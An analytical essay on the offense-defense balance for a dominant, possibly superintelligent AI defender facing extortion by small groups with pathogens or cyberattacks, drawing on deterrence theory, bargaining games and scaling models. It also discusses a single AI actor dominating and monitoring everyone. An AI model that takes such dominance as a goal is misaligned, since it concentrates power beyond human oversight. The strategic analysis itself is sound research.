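# The offense-defense balance for catastrophic attacks on a superintelligent defender

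## What a weaker actor could threaten, and what it means to deny the threat

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to carry out a given attack with the resources needed to prevent it. Political scientists developed the idea to study wars between states. Researchers who study advanced AI have since applied it to a *dominant defender*, an AI system or a group controlling one that greatly exceeds every rival in capability and resources and has to protect what it values from them. Its rivals could not defeat it outright, but they might still be able to hurt it with an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack or some other means of mass destruction that takes few resources. The defender would never need to bargain with anyone if it could make all such means ineffective, but if a few of them still took few resources to use and were hard to stop, the people who held them could keep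 making demands.

Suppose forty people have built an airborne pathogen that kills most of those who catch it. They threaten to release it in several large cities unless the dominant defender gives them a province to govern as they please. The defender may itself be software that cannot be infected, but the group knows that the defender cares about people who can be.

The defender can pay. It can announce that it will hunt down everyone involved if the release goes ahead. Or it can see to it that a release would do little harm, through filtered air, masks, early detection and quick treatment, and then ignore the demand. (It can also refuse without any of this and hope that the group is bluffing, which works until it meets a group that is not.)

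The forty are attempting *extortion*, which means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. If a sect wanted the deaths for their own sake, offering it a province would not dissuade it, and the defender's only concern would be to stop it. The forty are threatening deaths to get land. As the economist Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, and its only purpose, apart from sport and revenge, is to influence what somebody does.

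Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, assigns payoffs to a threat of this sort. If nobody makes a threat, both sides score 0. If the target gives in to a threat, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. This is extortion because carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made one. Why a target should believe such a threat, and when making one benefits the threatener, are questions for bargaining theory.

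The same numbers help show what defenses would have to achieve. A target convinced that the threat is real would concede anything up to 10 to avoid it. Suppose its defenses cut the harm from 10 to 3. The demand for 5 now fails, because conceding 5 is worse for the target than suffering the attack, but a demand for 2 could still succeed. A threatener's *residual leverage* is the largest concession it can still extract once the defenses are in place, which here is 3. A defense that prevents 70% of the harm, which is good by ordinary standards, can therefore still leave the defender with a reason to concede.

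### Punishment and denial

Retaliating and making the release harmless correspond to two terms from Cold War strategy. *Deterrence by punishment* means discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation, and *deterrence by denial* means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Both terms go back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, and *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) cites his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) for them. Snyder was writing about Western Europe facing the Soviet Union, where troops who could block an advance served denial and nuclear weapons served punishment. He conceded that no absolutely sharp line separates the two functions. A raid on the forty's laboratory, for instance, would serve both.

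How well punishment works depends on what the attacker expects. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives a formula that goes back to the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C is the cost of the attack to the aggressor, R is the damage it expects from the retaliation, and B is the benefit it expects from the attack. Put B at 10, C at 1 and R at 20. The threat of punishment then works so long as the aggressor rates the chance of retaliation above about 32%. If the aggressor cares little for its own survival, so that R drops to 1, the chance has to exceed 83%.

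A pathogen doesn't identify who released it, and forty people who expect to die anyway have little to lose, so p and R can both be unfavorable to the defender. Zilincik and Sweijs also count poor attribution among the present-day conditions that strain deterrence by punishment. An extortionist has to collect the ransom, which gives the defender more to target than an anonymous attacker would. Taking possession of a province is conspicuous, but collecting a ransom in digital currency is much less so.

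Drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph, Yamashita fits denial into the same formula: the defender's response is highly likely, does modest damage and is easy for the aggressor to estimate, whereas punishment is less likely, does great damage and is hard to estimate. This description suits an army that meets another army at a border, but it fits filtered air poorly because a filter does no damage to the people who released the pathogen. Any deterrent effect of the filter must come through B, which is a given in the formula.

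This case also differs from Snyder's setting, where forces of denial stop soldiers from seizing ground. The forty don't try to seize the province they want, but expect their threat to make the defender hand it over. To deny them the province, the defender has to make the threatened harm matter so little that it has no reason to give up the province to avoid it.

In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) modeled how a defender should divide its military resources between denial and punishment before a war. The best division depends on relative strength. In the model, inferior parties rely on punishment alone, while superior ones build both. The result for inferior parties fits the forty well enough, since they can only hurt civilians. The result for superior parties applies less easily to a dominant defender, because punishment in the model works by damaging the aggressor's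 civilian values, and a small group in hiding has few of those.

Whether the attacker has to know about the defense depends on what the defender wants to achieve, as Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defense suggests. Deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces an enemy's capability to do damage. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, finds the same split in the literature on denial. Writers in one tradition, which grew out of nuclear strategy, treat denial as a way to persuade an adversary, so they want the adversary to see it. Writers in the other, which grew out of naval strategy, treat denial as a way to restrict what an adversary can do, whatever the adversary thinks. Zilincik illustrates the difference with an example close to the present case, in which a society that makes itself more resilient reduces the consequences of a terrorist's act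 but leaves the terrorist as free to act as before.

For a dominant defender, whether its defenses physically work matters more than whether attackers believe they do. If its filters work and it knows that they work, it can refuse the forty even if they doubt it. Their beliefs do affect whether they make the threat, and whether they release the pathogen to find out. Zilincik and Sweijs make the general point that denial capabilities remain useful for defense after deterrence has failed. A secret means of retaliation would not help at that stage, because punishment protects nobody from a pathogen that has already been released. Publicizing the filters may discourage threats, but it also shows the next group what it must design around.

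Denial can act at several points between the making of a weapon and the harm it does. Zilincik and Sweijs distinguish four, and the table adds plausible examples for a pathogen and for a cyberattack.

| Where denial acts | Against a pathogen | Against a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacker can use the weapon ("capability elimination") | Controls on the sale of synthetic DNA; a raid on the laboratory | Disabling the attacker's own machines |
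| On the way to the target ("operational paralysis") | Intercepting the people who carry it | Blocking hostile traffic |
| On contact ("tactical degradation") | Filtered air and masks | Software without the flaw that the attacker relies on |
| After the damage ("strategic effect reduction") | Treatment, vaccines, isolation of cases | Backups and fast restoration |

Capability elimination looks like the most attractive option for a party with overwhelming power, and Zilincik and Sweijs note that it can in principle apply worldwide. Their historical cases include the Allied commando attacks on the heavy water plants of the Nazi nuclear program, and Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities. In both cases, the defender knew where to look. Eliminating the capability of unknown groups of forty would mean watching everyone who could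 conceivably build the weapon. A defender that values other people's freedom would be sacrificing some of what it set out to protect. Filters, masks and medicines would intrude much less on people who have threatened nobody.

### A ratio with three blanks to fill

Robert Jervis popularized the offense-defense balance in 1978, in an article on why states that want only security still arm against each other. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance more precisely in 1998 as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces.

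Territory was a sensible measure of success in land wars, but for a pathogen or malicious software, analysts have to define success, and the ratio can change enormously with the definition. Killing a hundred people in an airport may be cheap and very hard to prevent, while killing half of humanity would involve different costs for both sides. The ratio also depends on the attacker, since a state laboratory and forty amateurs would spend different amounts on the same weapon, and on the defender, since a city with air filtration in its buildings is a different target from one without it. The claim that "biology favors the attacker" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker, the defender and the objective. Even then, the ratio can shift as both sides invest more.

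An extortionist can succeed with less power than a conqueror needs. The forty extortionists only have to be able to do enough harm that the defender would rather give up a province than suffer it. They may be able to do that much harm without destroying the defender or even noticeably weakening it, so a defense that guarantees the defender's survival could leave their leverage intact.

### Where the question came from

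Clifton wrote the 2020 work with the payoffs above as a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid conflict between powerful AI systems. One of its topics is whether the arrival of such systems would leave power concentrated in one actor or spread over several. Clifton calls concentration "prima facie preferable" for avoiding conflict, because conflict becomes less likely as a single dominant actor becomes more likely, at least once that actor has achieved dominance. But he immediately doubts that the matter is so simple, since scholars of international relations have long argued over which distributions of power are safest.

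Clifton's agenda also lists extortion among the potentially disastrous failures of cooperation. It proposes predicting shifts in the offense-defense balance, such as whether leading AI developers could protect themselves against cyberattacks. Clifton suggests case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to examine what people lose and gain by making threats, who else gets hurt, and what makes a target vulnerable. He is unsure how much researchers could learn from these cases about dealings between advanced AI systems.

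Having nearly all the world's resources does not by itself end coercion if forty people can threaten a hundred million lives. This seems to weaken the initial case that a single dominant actor would end conflict. That case is plausible because conflict normally requires two parties who can each do the other serious harm, and a dominant actor has no rival of comparable strength. But a rival needs comparable strength only where harm takes roughly as many resources to inflict as to prevent. One could reply that an actor open to such threats is not really dominant, but that makes the claim true by definition and leaves open whether overwhelming capability and resources bring dominance in this stronger sense.

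Suppose an attack costs a million dollars and the defense against it costs a billion. That thousandfold disadvantage would ruin a defender who was only as rich as the attacker. But a defender with a trillion dollars, a million times what the attacker spent, could stop the attack with a thousandth of its wealth. If there were a thousand different attacks, each needing its own billion-dollar defense, stopping them all would take the entire trillion. Whether wealth is enough depends largely on whether one defense covers many attacks, and on whether there are attacks that no amount of money would stop.

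Much of Clifton's agenda concerns remedies that do not depend on physical defenses, such as "surrogate goals", in which an agent adopts an additional goal so that threats target that goal and carrying them out does no real damage. A dominant defender would have little need for such remedies against weaker actors if it could make their attacks ineffective, but otherwise its dominance would leave the problem of threats partly unsolved.

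Clifton writes about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow tools used by humans could meet that definition. "Superintelligent" is a stricter term. A dominant defender qualifies only if it is far better than any rival, including human organizations with their own AI systems, at the research, engineering and planning that attack and defense require. This standard is relative, so if attackers become more capable and the defender does not, its advantage shrinks. A superintelligent defender would also still need physical defenses, such as filters in every building, to be manufactured and installed.

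As of October 2026, no AI system is a dominant defender in this sense, so today's systems can provide only indirect evidence about one. Researchers can use formal models to work out how the balance shifts under stated assumptions about cost, and bargaining theory to work out what concessions a threatener can expect, but both sets of conclusions depend on the assumptions. Historical cases involve real attackers and defenders, all of ordinary human ability. Engineering calculations for filters and masks rest on physics that will also apply to a far more capable defender, though they cover only the attacks that somebody has thought to calculate. In controlled tests, researchers can measure what present AI adds to attack and defense, under conditions they choose. Ransomware and intrusions on live networks involve criminals whom no experimenter controls, but the victims are far from dominant.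 Beyond this evidence there are only arguments and forecasts, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some undiscovered technology could make mass destruction easy.

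## Models of how the balance shifts as both sides invest more

If an attacker and a defender both double their spending, the ratio of their budgets stays the same, but the attack can still become easier or harder. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones ruled this out in 1995 by defining the offense-defense balance as the investment ratio at which the attacker wins. Under his definition, if $3 million of offense is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, then $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) dropped the assumption that only the ratio matters and worked out how an attacker's prospects change as both sides invest more.

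They did so with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the attacker's and the defender's investments into the probability that an attack succeeds. Their version also allows for degrees of success:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success, which might be a probability or an amount of captured territory. Investment can mean money, capabilities such as armored divisions, or the utility that each side gives up. A dominant defender could spend more money than an attacker and still give up less utility, because spending a billion dollars would hurt it less than spending a million would hurt the forty people with the pathogen.

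Garfinkel and Dafoe track the balance in two ways. The first is to hold the ratio of investments fixed and see how well the attacker does as both sides invest more. The second is to hold the attacker's success fixed and divide the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that achieves it, so a higher number means an easier attack. When these measures rise with investment at low levels and fall with it at high levels, the conflict shows *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

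### Armies on a border

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker has to break through a defensive line somewhere along N points. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs B times as many troops as the defender at the point it strikes. Military analysts traditionally put B at 3. At most M troops can fight at one point before they get in each other's way. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can up to the limit. At each point, the force that gets through is the attacker's strength there minus B times the defender's, or zero if that is negative.

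Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case of ten points and a required ratio of 2, measuring armies in units of the largest force that fits on one point. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts all of it at one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, the attacker breaks through at two points, and a total of 1.2 units get through. The total is still 1.2 with three units each, but falls to 0.8 with four. With five units each, every point has half a unit of defenders, which is enough to stop the largest force the attacker can bring there.

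Once the defender has five units, the size of the attacking army no longer matters, because the attacker has no room to deploy extra troops. With fewer than five, the defender can fail to stop even a much smaller army. If the defender has four units and the attacker has one, for example, the defender can place only 0.4 units at each point, and 0.2 units of the attacking force get through. Being much stronger than the attacker would therefore help a dominant defender only if it had enough forces to cover the whole line.

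Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 as a historical illustration. Allied disinformation led the German army to spread itself over many plausible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber it on the beaches they chose. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both armies had been far larger, the Germans could have defended every site they considered plausible. In a much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, larger forces also help the attacker at first and the defender later.

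### Flaws in software

The same paper contains a model of the search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner does not want. If the attacker discovers a vulnerability that the defender has missed, it has a *zero day*. The system has N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average, at random. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

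E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of them that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. That number rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and to zero with ten.

The other measure is how much effort an attacker needs to expect to find one zero day, which shows how large a lead the defender needs. Against a defender who spends five units, the attacker needs only two. Against eight units it needs five, and against nine it needs all ten. Past nine, the attacker can't expect to find a zero day however much effort it spends. A defender can therefore outspend the attacker two and a half times and still leave one zero day to be found, but it can then eliminate nearly all the vulnerabilities by roughly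 doubling its effort.

What a catastrophic attacker needs is usually one way in, so a probability is more useful than an average. The following simplified example is only an illustration. Suppose the attacker finds each of N flaws with probability a and the defender finds each with probability d, all independently, and the attack succeeds if the attacker has at least one flaw that the defender has missed. Each flaw is usable with probability a(1 − d), so the chance of success is

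1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

The expected number of usable flaws is N × a(1 − d), which is the formula of Garfinkel and Dafoe with a standing for A/N and d for D/N. With ten flaws, the example gives these results:

| Attacker finds each flaw with probability | Defender finds each flaw with probability | Expected usable flaws | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
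| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5% |

When the two sides are equal, the attack first becomes more likely to succeed as both invest more, and then much less likely. In the last row, the defender has a large lead, but this lowers the attacker's chance of success only from about 9% to about 5%. Most of the protection comes from the defender's 0.99, since even an attacker who found every flaw would succeed only about 10% of the time. A lead is valuable here mainly because a defender with more resources is more likely to reach 0.99.

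The result also depends heavily on N, the number of flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the defender in the last row would leave five usable flaws on average, and the attack would succeed more than 99% of the time. To bring that back down to 5%, the defender would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws. But some attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, for example, exploited four zero days in Windows. If an attack required four flaws, its chance of success in the second row would drop from 94% to about 22%.

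### Why the pattern appears, and where it fails

In both models the attacker profits at first from points that the defender has covered thinly, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. Later the defender covers every point as fully as it can, and the gaps disappear. They call this defensive saturation. More generally, they show that four conditions together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

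- A point that the defender covers fully is safe.
- Above some level of investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- At some lower level, at least one point is probably exposed.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the target with probability Q, then the expected number of hits is

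Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is one half and every surviving missile hits, a defender with two interceptors per missile takes an average of 2.5 hits from ten missiles and 25 from a hundred, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. To reverse this, the defender would have to fill the sky with so many interceptors that no path to the target remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would start to interfere with each other. They consider this kind of saturation more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn.

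This bad result assumes that the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same, and a dominant defender could raise it. With ten interceptors per missile, only about one missile in a thousand gets through. A defender with ten thousand interceptors facing a thousand missiles would then take about one hit, which is still a catastrophe if each missile can destroy a city. Whether a defender can maintain ten interceptors per missile depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of one more missile with the cost of the interceptors needed to stop it.

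Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest asking whether filters and masks protect reliably wherever people use them, and whether the defender can reach nearly every place where people share air, including private homes and crowded buses. Contagion makes a single gap more dangerous, since people who catch the disease there carry it elsewhere. But full coverage may be unnecessary, because an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

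One assumption of the flaw model is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may cause such overlap. If two equal sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero days. But an attacker who knows the defender's methods can search where those methods are weak. If each side finds half of the flaws and the two halves don't overlap, the attacker can use everything it finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders find, so searching for flaws does defenders little good. His conclusion holds in the model when the defender finds few flaws, but not when the defender finds nearly all of them.

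Another assumption is that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns leave the basic mechanism intact. Diminishing returns do, however, increase the effort needed to reach saturation. Suppose each unit of effort finds one random flaw, which the defender may already know about. Finding 99% of the flaws then takes about 4.6 times as many units of effort as there are flaws, and finding 99.99% takes about 9.2 times as many. A defender with very large resources could put in that much effort, but those resources would help much less if its methods could not detect the remaining flaws.

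The model also leaves out new flaws, which keep appearing as developers change software. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones arrive. How quickly current AI systems find and fix flaws is an empirical question. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that somebody has to pay for the defense, which many companies may not do. A dominant defender that controlled the machines it depended on could decide to pay for their defense, but it might have less control over the hospitals and power stations that serve the people it wanted to protect.

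*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a later article for a general audience, distinguishes between technology that provides more of an existing capability and technology that creates a new one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling result covers only the first kind. It can help predict what happens when both sides get better tools for finding flaws, because better tools have the same effect as more effort. It can't help predict the effect of a weapon that nobody has thought of, and they accept that AI's largest effect may come from an unforeseen change like this. A defender could saturate every known point of attack and still have no defenses at a new one.

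### Repeated attempts

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round, in which both sides commit everything at once. They suspect that several rounds would usually leave the scaling pattern unchanged, but they have not examined this in depth. Even if they are right, repetition matters for a defender that must not fail even once. Suppose its defenses stop 99% of attempts. If 100 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

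Independence means that each attempt has its own 1% chance of success. That would be reasonable if attempts succeeded or failed because of accidents, such as a guard looking the wrong way. But the 1% may instead reflect doubt about whether the defense works at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a filter design has a defect, and that all 100 attackers use a pathogen that would exploit it. Then there is a 99% chance that none succeeds and a 1% chance that all do. The average number of successes is one, the same as with independent attempts. A defender that mainly fears a single breach would prefer the shared defect, while one that could survive a few breaches but not a hundred would prefer independent failures.

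Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. In a hypothetical case, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure teaches the defender enough to halve the chance of the next. The total chance that any attempt succeeds then stays below 2%, however many there are. If each failure lowers the next attempt's chance by only a twentieth, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 18%, compared with 63% if the defender learns nothing.

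Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a more general result about learning, for attacks on AI systems. Their defender faces N possible attacks. In each round, it discovers any attack that still works with a probability of at least ε, repairs the weakness by the next round and never loses a repair. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

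N × (1 − ε)^t

This holds even if the rounds are not independent. It also means the required number of rounds grows slowly with the number of attacks. With a 5% chance of discovering each attack per round, 231 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that the defense is complete against 1,000 possible attacks, and 369 are enough for a million. Halving the chance of discovery roughly doubles the required number of rounds, so a defender gains a lot from searching well.

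The guarantee disappears when the set of possible attacks keeps growing. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, a language model that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that were too long to fit into shorter ones. The defender will still eventually block any particular attack, but at any given time others may remain unblocked. Biology and computing may both be open-ended in this way, in which case a dominant defender could keep closing gaps forever without closing them all.

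The balance also depends on how the defender discovers weaknesses in each round, which can be through its own tests, failed attacks, or successful attacks. Learning from a successful attack is tolerable when the loss is a stolen password, but not when a pathogen kills millions. Majumdar and Chavan find in numerical experiments that faster repair can shorten the time a system is compromised without making a compromise less likely. Fast repair therefore helps little if the attacker does all the damage at once. A dominant defender would have to learn mostly from tests, and its research ability should help it do so, since it could invent and try out attacks much faster than its rivals.

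### Attackers who adapt

Attackers learn from failures as well. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, includes this in a contest success function for cyberattacks in which the attacker's spending on AI has two effects. It makes the attack more powerful, and it makes whatever defenses the defender has installed less effective, for instance by finding ways to evade a detection system. If the chance of a breach is one half before either side invests, his function reduces to

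h / (h + 1 + e)

where h is the power of the attack, which starts at 1, and e is the effective strength of the added defenses. As an illustration, a defender who raises e from 0 to 8 cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 10%. If the attacker then doubles its power, the chance rises to 18%. If the same spending also halves the effect of the defenses, the chance rises to 29%. This second effect grows with what the defender has spent, because there is more defense to wear down.

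Bono then considers a defender that protects many systems at once. If what it learns from an attack on one system doesn't help it protect the others, its effort is diluted, and in the extreme case each system's protection shrinks toward nothing as the number of systems grows. If every lesson carries over fully, the number of systems doesn't affect the relative effectiveness of attack and defense. This gives some reason to expect a single dominant defender to do better than thousands of companies with the same total resources. No company sees the attacks on all the others, and each has reasons to keep its own information private. A dominant defender that monitored everything could apply a lesson from one system to all the others by the next day. The monitoring would also have drawbacks for the people who used those systems.

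### When a stronger offense leaves states better off

The models so far assume that defenders want offense to be weak. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, reach a less obvious conclusion for states. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and then decide whether to attack. If one attacks, its chance of winning is

m × (attacker's arms) / (m × (attacker's arms) + defender's arms)

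where m is the advantage of offense. At m = 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance. At m = 3, an attacker with equal arms wins 75% of the time. The loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never has to arm again.

The welfare of the two states is U-shaped in m. When defense is very strong, peace takes few arms to maintain and both states do well. As m rises, each must spend more to deter the other, and their welfare falls. Eventually they can no longer afford deterrence, and they fight. Once offense has the advantage, though, raising m further makes them better off again. They spend less on arms, because striking first matters more than having the larger army, and their wars end sooner. If offense has a tenfold advantage, a war takes 1.1 military operations on average, compared with 11 if defense has the same advantage. The states do worst in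 the middle, where they spend heavily in peacetime and fight long wars. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where siege cannon helped end more than a century of civil war by making it possible to unify the country.

Only the left side of the U seems to apply to a dominant defender. As attacks become easier, the defender has to spend more to prevent them, and its welfare falls. Welfare recovers on the right side because a quick war permanently removes the only rival. A dominant defender has, in effect, already won that war, and the remaining threats come from small groups that others can replace. Even if it captured all forty people in the pathogen example, another forty could attempt the same attack. A group of this size also has no hope of ruling the defender's territory, which is what the winner gains in the model.

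Another reason for caution is that the formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' arms. If both sides double their arms, the attacker's chance of success stays the same, so the formula cannot represent the scaling that Garfinkel and Dafoe found. It may also overstate the safety of a huge lead. At m = 3, an attacker with a thousandth of the defender's arms has a 0.3% chance of success, whereas in the border model a defender with a much larger army can still leave gaps. Bressler and colleagues intended their formula for wars between states of equal strength, for which it is a reasonable choice.

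They also warn against reading their result as a case for uniting the world by force. The result does not apply if war would harm even the winner more than victory would benefit it, as may be true between nuclear powers. A bad regime may also be harder to remove if it rules a larger territory.

### Many balances at once

Each of these models covers one type of attack. A 2026 essay from The Course Correct argues that it is a mistake to speak of "the" offense-defense balance, because the balance depends on the attacker, the defender and the objective. According to the essay, people who want to speed up defensive technology often make this mistake. It also argues that strengthening a defender in one conflict can weaken it in another.

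The essay's example has three imaginary countries and gives each balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. For Countryland to seize half of Nationplace, the balance is 3:1, which favors defense. For Nationplace to seize half of Countryland, it is 1:6, which strongly favors offense. Multiplying the two gives a compound balance of 1:2, so both countries have reason to attack first. Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which raise the second balance from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1, so far making both countries safer.

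A third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It has not used the weapon on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, but the new walls would keep the disease inside Countryland. The compound balance between these two countries is now 1:50, and its geometric mean with 3:1 is the square root of 0.02 × 3, or about 1:4. By the essay's measure, the system as a whole favors offense once the walls are up. The essay gives no figure for Countryland and Stateground before the walls, so we can't tell how far the walls shifted the balance. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether averaging is the right way to combine balances.

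Part of this objection does not apply to a dominant defender. The compound balance matters because either country might attack first, but in some cases, such as the essay's example of lone-wolf bioterrorism, the roles of attacker and defender are fixed. Another difficulty is that one party's defenses may redirect attackers to somebody else. Bono argues this about companies, though he does not derive it formally, and concludes that they spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information. A defender that cares about everyone who might be hit gains nothing by redirecting an attack from one target to another, and it can plan all of its defenses together.

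The superintelligent defender cannot avoid the mechanism in the story of the walls. The forty attackers may hesitate to release their pathogen because it could kill them and their families. If the defender hands out good masks and an effective vaccine, the attackers can use them too, which makes a release safer for them. Partial protection could therefore make an attack more likely but less deadly.

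Averaging the balances would also mislead a dominant defender, because attackers choose which weapon to use. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, nine with a balance of 100:1 in the defender's favor and one with a balance of 50:1 in the attacker's favor. The geometric mean is about 43:1 in the defender's favor, which looks very secure, but attackers would choose the tenth kind.Спending more on defense against the other nine would not reduce the damage they could threaten with the tenth.

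## Bargaining models of when defenses remove a threatener's leverage

An attacker with the weapon that a defender is least able to stop must still use it to win a concession. A simple game gives an upper limit on that concession. A threatener demands a payment and attacks if the defender refuses. The attack succeeds with probability q, and a successful attack destroys D units of what the defender values, so the defender's average loss from refusing is qD. A risk-neutral defender, which cares only about its average loss, would pay up to qD if it were sure that the attack would follow a refusal. This maximum payment is the threatener's residual leverage.

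Suppose a successful attack would do 1,000 units of damage and has an even chance of succeeding. The threatener can extract up to 500. If better defenses cut the chance of success to one in a thousand, the threatener can extract at most 1. But if an attack would do a billion units of damage, the threatener can extract up to 1,000 even when the chance of success is only one in a million. That is twice the limit for the smaller attack before defenses improved.

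Denial therefore ends bargaining only if q is low enough relative to D. If the forty people with the pathogen threaten a hundred million lives, a one-in-a-million chance of success still means a hundred deaths on average. A defender that cared about those people would probably not give up a province to save a hundred of them, but it might make a smaller concession. How far engineers could lower q for a pathogen depends on filters, masks and the behavior of airborne particles.

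In the game, q is the defender's estimate, and a few hundred tests can't confirm that it is as low as one in a million. Suppose the defender is 99% sure that its filters hold q to one in a million, but sees a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that raises it to one in ten. Its overall estimate is then about one in a thousand, and a threat to do a billion units of damage is worth about a million to the threatener instead of 1,000. Nearly all of that leverage comes from the defender's doubt about its filters, so more testing might reduce the leverage more than slightly better filters would.

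The defender also has to compare the cost of more defense with the cost of paying. Against the billion-unit attack, halving q would lower the leverage from 1,000 to 500. If this improvement cost 10,000, it would save the defender money only if it expected more than twenty such threats. Attackers who want destruction for its own sake give the defender a further reason to build.

### Whether the threatener would go through with it

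The model so far assumes that the threatener will certainly attack if the defender refuses to pay. But after a refusal, attacking would only add to the threatener's losses, as in Clifton's example. If the defender thinks the threatener would attack with probability r, the leverage falls to rqD. With r at 10%, the threat that was worth 500 is worth 50.

A threatener that plans further demands may attack to build a reputation. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes a similar motive in small states and groups that fight losing wars against larger ones to show that they are hard to subdue, such as Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. Low q weakens this motive, because a failed attack mostly shows how strong the defenses are. A threatener can also give up the choice of whether to attack, for instance by building a device that releases the pathogen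 unless somebody stops it.

Low q also discourages people from building the weapon. Suppose building one costs 100. In the smaller example, a group could profit by up to 400 when q was one half, but it would lose at least 99 when q was one in a thousand. The defender only has to reduce the leverage below 100 to make building a weapon for extortion unprofitable. With the billion-unit attack, however, the group could still make up to 900. A group that already has a weapon, perhaps a stolen one, won't count the cost of building it and might demand even a small sum.

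The Effective Altruism Foundation's online edition of Clifton's agenda warns of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to commit itself before the other does. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and one throws out the steering wheel so that the other has to swerve. If an AI system commits to carrying out a threat and the defender commits to refusing all threats, the attack goes ahead. The defender's expected loss is then qD. Good defenses lower this loss, which makes it less risky for the defender to commit and easier for others to believe that it has.

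Transparency could help or hurt a defender. A country that monitors another closely will probably notice if it starts to build a doomsday device. But a threatener has less reason to commit itself irreversibly if nobody can see it do so, so monitoring also makes commitment more worthwhile. A dominant defender that watched everyone would face this problem, because everyone would know it was watching.

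### Proving that a secret weapon exists

The defender has to believe that the forty have a pathogen before it worries about whether they would release it. They could hand over a sample to prove it, but then the defender could identify the pathogen and start work on a vaccine.

Armed forces face the same problem with what Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an adversary learns of them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability. Adversaries are likely to disbelieve a country that claims such a capability without showing it.

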